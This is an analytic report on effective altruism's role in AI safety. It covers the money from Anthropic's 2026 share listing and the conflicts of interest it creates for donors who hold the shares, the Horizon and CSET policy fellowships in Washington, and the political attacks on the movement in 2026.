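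The best evidence of whether safety-minded employees change their companies' decisions would be internal records of when staff delayed a release or added a safeguard, and who had argued for it. An independent investigator could compare these records between companies with many such employees and companies with few. Without these records, outsiders mainly see what employees publish and what they say when they leave.

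According to *AI #185*, people were already becoming more willing to say that AI might kill everyone, and Coxon's resignation turned this change into an "avalanche". Someone who wants to slow AI development may therefore do more by resigning from an AI company than by working there for several more years. But the public listened to Coxon partly because he had worked at one, and later resignations will probably attract less attention.

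There is better evidence that some individual jobs at Anthropic reduce the risk of catastrophe than that the company as a whole does. Researchers at Anthropic can study models that outsiders cannot fully examine, and other companies can use what they publish. Anthropic's overall effect on the risk depends on how much it has sped up its competitors, and nobody has a good estimate of that. The company could also do more harm now than in 2021, because a company at the front of the field puts more pressure on its competitors than one that follows.

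### The money from the 2026 share listing

Anthropic filed confidentially for a share listing in June 2026. A public listing makes it easier for early investors and employees to sell their stakes (Fortune, 2026). The shares began trading on 19 November at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth about $112 billion at the offer price. The company has separately said it will put 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit.

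The value of these promises changes with the share price. Nolan reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and closer to $1 trillion by 28 November.

| Value of the company | Founders' pledges | Company's 5% fund |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | $112 billion | $75 billion |
| $1.76 trillion | $131 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $75 billion | $50 billion |

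Even the lowest of these figures is very large by the movement's standards. Coefficient Giving and its predecessors have directed about $8 billion to all causes since 2014. If the founders gave 1% of their pledges to AI safety, the gift would be worth $1.1 billion at the offer price, more than half of what all funders expect to spend on the field in 2026.

Employees will also have money to give. Anthropic matches their gifts of equity with its own shares, and *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company gave three shares for every one donated under a programme for early staff. Roughly half of all employees take part in donation matching, but many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

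Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI risk. Charities that work on extreme poverty and animal welfare are also preparing for it, and Anthropic has said it might use its own fund to address the effects of AI on jobs. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes. He still expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier donors, because they believe the technology is both very promising and very dangerous.

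### Donors who own part of the company

The new money creates a conflict of interest for AI risk research, because many of the field's future donors will be richer if Anthropic does well. The field exists partly to find out whether companies such as Anthropic are building something too dangerous, and to support rules that would restrain them if they are.

Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion of Anthropic shares and is considering a $20 million grant to campaign for a new safety law. If the law passed, it would reduce the company's value by 5%, and the foundation would lose $500 million. Even if the grant raised the law's chance of passing by only four percentage points, the expected loss would be $20 million, which doubles the cost of the grant. A grant for technical research that the company welcomes would not have this extra cost.

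This can affect donors' choices even if they are not greedy. Someone who plans to spend every dollar on malaria nets has a good moral reason to want the shares to rise, and may find it easy to believe that a strict law would do more harm than good. Researchers who hope for a grant could also become more careful about criticising the company, even if no donor asks them to.

In 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit so that they would not profit from it personally. This removes their personal financial reason to favour the company, but as long as the non-profit keeps the shares, the money it has for good causes still depends on Anthropic's success. Selling the shares and diversifying would further reduce the conflict of interest, though the non-profit would miss any later gains.

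Anthropic says its own fund will not use its shares for lobbying or political donations. The rule stops the company from using the fund to buy political influence, but it also means that lobbying for stricter AI laws will need other donors. Because the company will own the fund outright, the fund is unlikely to give money to Anthropic's harshest critics.

Employees face the same conflict on a smaller scale. Carlsmith said he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to have his shares lose their value, but recognised that some risk of bias would remain. In a comment on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why he was comfortable taking equity at all. The reader thought that anyone who might judge a model unsafe should not stand to lose huge sums by saying so. This is a sensible precaution, and a company that wanted honest warnings could offer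 staff in such jobs a higher salary instead of shares.

The OpenAI Foundation has an even closer tie to the company it might need to criticise. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, and appoints the company's board. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that other funders doubt the foundation's independence. One called its early grants to non-profits, including a $40.5 million round, embarrassingly small for a foundation with such resources.

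Anthropic's employees could make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving, because hundreds of people deciding separately will support a wider range of projects than one foundation would. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But these donors all hold shares in the same company, so a fall in the share price would reduce all their gifts at once. Charities will be safer if donors sell early and donate the cash, which most employees cannot do before the spring.

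## Policy fellowships in Washington and the political backlash

Safety-minded employees try to change AI companies from inside, but governments can also change them. Open Philanthropy started a large programme of AI policy work in Washington in January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT was released.

### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

That month Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on national security and new technology. The grant was nearly twice the size of the one to OpenAI.

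Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argues that if AI kept improving, politicians would face more demands to act, and the right action would depend on details nobody could foresee in 2019. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted officials to have good advisers. It also thought that people in defence and foreign policy cared too much about keeping a technological lead over rivals. A lead does not prevent accidents or arms races, and focusing only on staying ahead may make both more likely.

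Much of the case for the grant depended on Jason Matheny, the centre's first director. He had run the American intelligence services' research agency, and Open Philanthropy believed he shared its interest in doing good cost-effectively. His founding staff included former officials from the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security, as well as Helen Toner, who came from Open Philanthropy and later joined OpenAI's board. Luke Muehlhauser, who had led the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky criticised it in 2012, assessed the grant for Open Philanthropy.

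Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He joined the Biden administration in 2021, but that August Open Philanthropy gave the centre another $38.9 million, bringing the total to about $102 million. CSET made Toner its interim executive director in September 2025, and she has since taken the post permanently.

### From CSET to Horizon

Remco Zwetsloot helped to launch CSET and studied the AI workforce there. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said that when he was hiring in 2019, many applicants knew the technology well but had no policy experience, which made them risky to employ. It was often easier to hire policy specialists and teach them the basics of AI. Zwetsloot knew of few programmes that could train the technical applicants, and Open Philanthropy agreed to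 start one with him in charge.

Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* records $2,869,940 for the first 15 fellows, about $191,000 each, including some of the programme's running costs. Ten fellows went to think tanks and research centres, three to federal departments and agencies, and two to the Senate.

At least four of the placements concerned health or biological threats. Two fellows went to the Johns Hopkins center, and one went to the Department of Health and Human Services and helped run the free distribution of COVID-19 tests and masks. Another, Shayna Korol, went to the Nuclear Threat Initiative and later wrote the paper with Yassif in which they called the pandemic a warning shot. Four of the ten think-tank fellows worked at organisations that Open Philanthropy already funded, so it was paying for both the host and the fellow.

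After this first round, the programme became an independent non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

### How Horizon chooses, pays and places a fellow

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists the steps in applying for the 2027 fellowship: written questions, references, interviews and a short paid work test. Applicants do not need policy experience, but they must show that they know their subject. These requirements would be the same for a virologist with a doctorate and a machine-learning engineer with five years' experience.

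From January to March, successful applicants train part-time from home. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work there. In April and May they decide which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. A virologist might try the health department, and an engineer might try the Commerce Department or a Senate committee. Horizon pays the fellows' salaries, but the host office supervises them and assigns their work. Placements last six months for junior fellows and a year for others, and fellows can often stay for a second term.

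| Level | Salary in 2023 | Salary for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow, usually a recent graduate | $70,000 | $78,000 |
| Fellow | $105,000 | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow, usually with at least 12 years' experience | – | $190,000 or more |

Zwetsloot said in 2023 that he did not want to offer salaries so high that they attracted people who would later refuse government pay. The standard salary has risen 24% since then, partly because of inflation.

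In a job advertisement from early 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said it had made more than 80 placements since 2022 and was preparing another 35 fellows, its largest group so far. Most fellows work on AI or biotechnology. According to Horizon, over 90% of former fellows have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, including at the State Department, the Pentagon and a national commission on biotechnology.

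This figure is high, but Horizon selects people who want such careers, and some would have ended up in Washington anyway. Founders Pledge interviewed several fellows for its donor evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, and all of them thought Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. But the sample was small, and Founders Pledge still thought it too early to judge the programme's effect on careers. Comparing fellows with narrowly rejected applicants would give better evidence, as it would for MATS.

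People can now take other routes as well. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* describes three months of supervised research in Washington for people entering AI policy. According to Opportunity Desk, Horizon also advertised a faster programme in summer 2026 for experts who could start work on AI security in federal offices as soon as possible.

### Politico's investigation

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the findings. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to help lead work on AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had recently proposed licences for AI, and his fellow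 had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two congressional committees involved in writing AI rules.

Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies immediately. Many of Politico's sources also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Days later, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded think tanks, most of them linked to effective altruism, had recently appeared in the city.

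Zwetsloot replied that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want to influence particular policies. He added that people who have worked at a large AI company are sometimes quite critical of it. Open Philanthropy said it had no active role in screening or placing fellows, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service.

Open Philanthropy's answer fits Horizon better than the first group of fellows. It had invited that group's applications in its own name, planned to pay some of the fellows directly and kept a say in whether to renew a fellowship. Zwetsloot says he nevertheless ran the project independently.

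The complaint about distant risks also has some basis in that first call, which sought people interested in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology. The fellows' work was more varied than that wording suggests. Zwetsloot mentioned technology infrastructure in Africa, biotechnology research in Russia and checking AI tools for fairness, though he naturally chose examples that answered his critics.

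A later Washington Examiner investigation, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, covered export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. Two fellows had worked on these controls, one for a House committee and one for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not reply when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

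Such a law would restrict chipmakers such as Nvidia and help the American companies that buy their products, which complicates the claim that the fellows protect large companies. Many people who want to keep advanced chips from China have no connection with effective altruism, so a fellow's work on the subject is weak evidence of a donor's influence.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest, whatever they advise. This is the strongest criticism, because Moskovitz still personally owned part of Anthropic in 2023. Horizon could answer much of it by publishing which bills each fellow worked on and when fellows recused themselves because of a conflict of interest.

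### Other privately paid staff in government

Members of Congress used outside experts long before Horizon existed. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, runs a well-known fellowship, and TechCongress runs another for technologists. In its 2021 call, Open Philanthropy noted that 100 offices wanted one of 30 AAAS congressional fellows in 2019, and that each TechCongress fellow received seven offers in 2020. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* announces 15 fellows for 2026, the program's 16th group. According to Lazzaro, a 1970 law lets non-profits pay for such staff in Congress and federal agencies.

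Horizon's arrangement is much the same, and both parties use it. The Examiner counted nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices that had taken its fellows. But Horizon was unusual in that one donor, with strong views about AI and financial ties to an AI company, supplied nearly all its early money.

Horizon's funding has become more mixed since then. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million from 11 funders, based on tax filings for 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million (39%). Another $14 million, almost half the total, came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both pass on money from donors they do not have to name, so outsiders cannot tell who originally gave it.

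Horizon also helps fund the older programmes. Cause IQ, a database of non-profits, lists Horizon grants of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. If Congress banned fellows funded partly by donors with an interest in AI, the ban could affect those programmes too.

The Trump administration has itself turned to technology companies for help. Euronews (2025) reported that its "US Tech Force" planned to recruit about 1,000 people for one or two years, more than eight times the number Horizon had placed or was preparing to place by early 2026. Companies could send experienced employees on leave to train and mentor the recruits. An employee who expects to return to a company has a more direct interest in its success than a fellow who has left it.

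### The attacks of 2026

Officials began to attack effective altruism by name. In mid-September 2026 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media. Forlini also quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, calling the movement's ideology "dangerous", and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accusing the movement of trying to force the military into submission. At about the same time, Altman and Dario Amodei publicly warned about AI, and Trump rejected an international slowdown. Forlini interprets the attacks as an attempt to discredit worries about AI before they led to legislation.

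In a memo, the White House accused the effective altruism movement of putting "shrimp over families", apparently a reference to its concern for animal welfare. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, claimed that organisations tied to the movement formed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that was pushing for tougher AI rules.

In October, Wang (2026) set out this claim in detail in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, arguing that effective altruists had planned to use the July cyberattack, an open letter and Coxon's resignation to win support for a slowdown. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 21 July. Two days later the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI systems, and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a revised version of another AI bill. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published the letter,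 *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the government to slow automated AI development. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise it.

### Whether grant records show a campaign

Wang's evidence about Guidelight is its leaders' careers and political donations. Page Hedley has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and worked at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025. Wang points out that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. But the fund collapsed before Hedley joined Longview and more than three years before the letter, so that money is not evidence of a plan in 2026.

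Wang's connection to Coefficient Giving is also indirect. Coefficient Giving provides most of the money for the Forecasting Research Institute, which Hedley advises, but a grant to the institute is not a grant to Guidelight. Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, gave to a political committee whose money came largely from a group that Anthropic supports. This suggests that Adler and Anthropic favoured some of the same candidates.

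The link to Encode is closer, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund is one of the group's declared supporters. The fund strongly favours AI in its grants, so its support for a group campaigning for AI rules is unsurprising. It is a separate donor from Coefficient Giving, and a shared interest in AI safety could explain why both fund work on the subject without any joint plan.

Lieu and Obernolte had both received donations from Anthropic, but these are better evidence of lobbying by a company than by a movement. Messages or grant proposals from before 21 July that described the campaign would be much stronger evidence. Without them, the cyberattack is a simpler explanation for why politicians and employees acted that month. Altman would also be a strange ally for effective altruists, whom many people had blamed for his removal in 2023. Advocates did work together on the letter, and common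 friends and donors may have helped, but such cooperation is normal in a campaign.

In a November 2024 forum post, *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance and policy grants, wrote that Open Philanthropy's AI teams spent almost no time advocating specific policies. He said that most of their money went to training people and to basic research, and that grantees often disagreed and sometimes campaigned for nearly opposite policies. The grants to CSET and Horizon fit this description because they paid mainly for expertise.

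He also wrote that the leading AI companies needed substantial regulation, and that groups receiving the money regularly proposed rules that nearly all those companies opposed. In 2019 Open Philanthropy had worried that CSET might bring regulation too early. By 2024 the official who had investigated that grant wanted more regulation, and the funder was supporting its advocates. Sacks is right that the movement's donors pay for advocacy of tougher rules. Politico's critics, who expected the same network to shield AI companies, seem less accurate. But Muehlhauser was describing his own employer, 20 months before the events in Wang's article, so his account is not enough to establish what happened in July 2026.

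Muehlhauser conceded that most people in AI policy were left of centre, and he called work with conservatives urgent and neglected. In the comments on the post, he said Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, but other donors had money for it. A commenter replied that those donors turned down most recommendations, so in practice conservative groups received much less. If so, Good Ventures, the movement's largest donor, had left the movement short of Republican allies before the administration turned against it.

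### The movement's defence and the public's fears

Effective altruists responded to the criticism in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (9 November 2026). Zach Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism said the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" that people sometimes misunderstood them. He saw the attention as a chance to explain them better, and said attendance at an October conference in New York showed the movement was recovering from the FTX scandal. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader, but admitted that this meant "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

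Robinson also objected to treating effective altruism and AI safety as the same thing, because global health had received much more money for many years. Muehlhauser had said the same of Open Philanthropy's giving in 2024. Global health may not stay ahead for long, given how fast Coefficient Giving's AI spending has grown.

The attacks do not seem to have reassured the public about AI. Forlini cites a Politico poll, reported in September 2026, in which 63% of Americans thought AI carried at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Forlini also thinks opposition to AI had grown since the administration's campaign began, but one poll cannot show a trend. If concern did grow, the July cyberattack and company leaders' warnings are more likely causes than a reaction to the government's posts.

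The poll shows that fear of AI now extends far beyond the movement. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended the New York conference, said that nobody would take the danger seriously today without the movement's pioneers. He probably exaggerates, because people can now see for themselves that AI agents cause harm. In 2014 the subject depended much more on a few donors and writers. The movement's donors still pay for much of the research that officials use to judge the risk, so expert knowledge depends on them more than public concern does.

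### Avoiding the label

In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) writes that many people now join AI safety because they care about AI, and that the field is becoming a separate movement. Many people Olvera knows work on subjects such as computer chips and cybersecurity, and would rather not be called "AI safety" either. Olvera, a former diplomat, knows the policy world well, but one person's acquaintances are not a representative sample.

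The movement's survey a year after the FTX collapse found that people were already dropping the name "effective altruism", well before September 2026. The name had never been prominent in Washington. Neither Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for fellows nor Horizon's call in summer 2026 mentioned it. Unlike the 2021 call, Horizon's does not mention long-term effects and asks for people who want to work on "the hardest problems in emerging technology policy".

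A student who saw the advertisement at Binghamton could therefore apply, train and take a job in Congress without joining the movement. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views and that some are sceptical of effective altruism. Some have published criticism of its most alarming arguments about AI. Many people in AI policy very likely never called themselves effective altruists, but only a survey of policy staff could show whether they are a majority.

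Some people avoid calling themselves effective altruists because they disagree with the movement, and others because the label could harm their careers. The career concern is understandable under an administration that treats effective altruism as an enemy, but avoiding the label makes connections harder for colleagues and voters to see. Public lists of donors would help more than asking each fellow about their philosophy, since someone can accept a funder's money without sharing its beliefs.

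There is little sign yet that the attacks have kept fellows out of government. Nearly all of Horizon's earlier fellows found a host. Horizon was still expanding in summer 2026, though it had planned that expansion before the September posts, and it intended to make most offers for 2027 by the end of November. If federal departments have become wary of people with ties to effective altruism, fewer fellows should find places there when they start looking in April.
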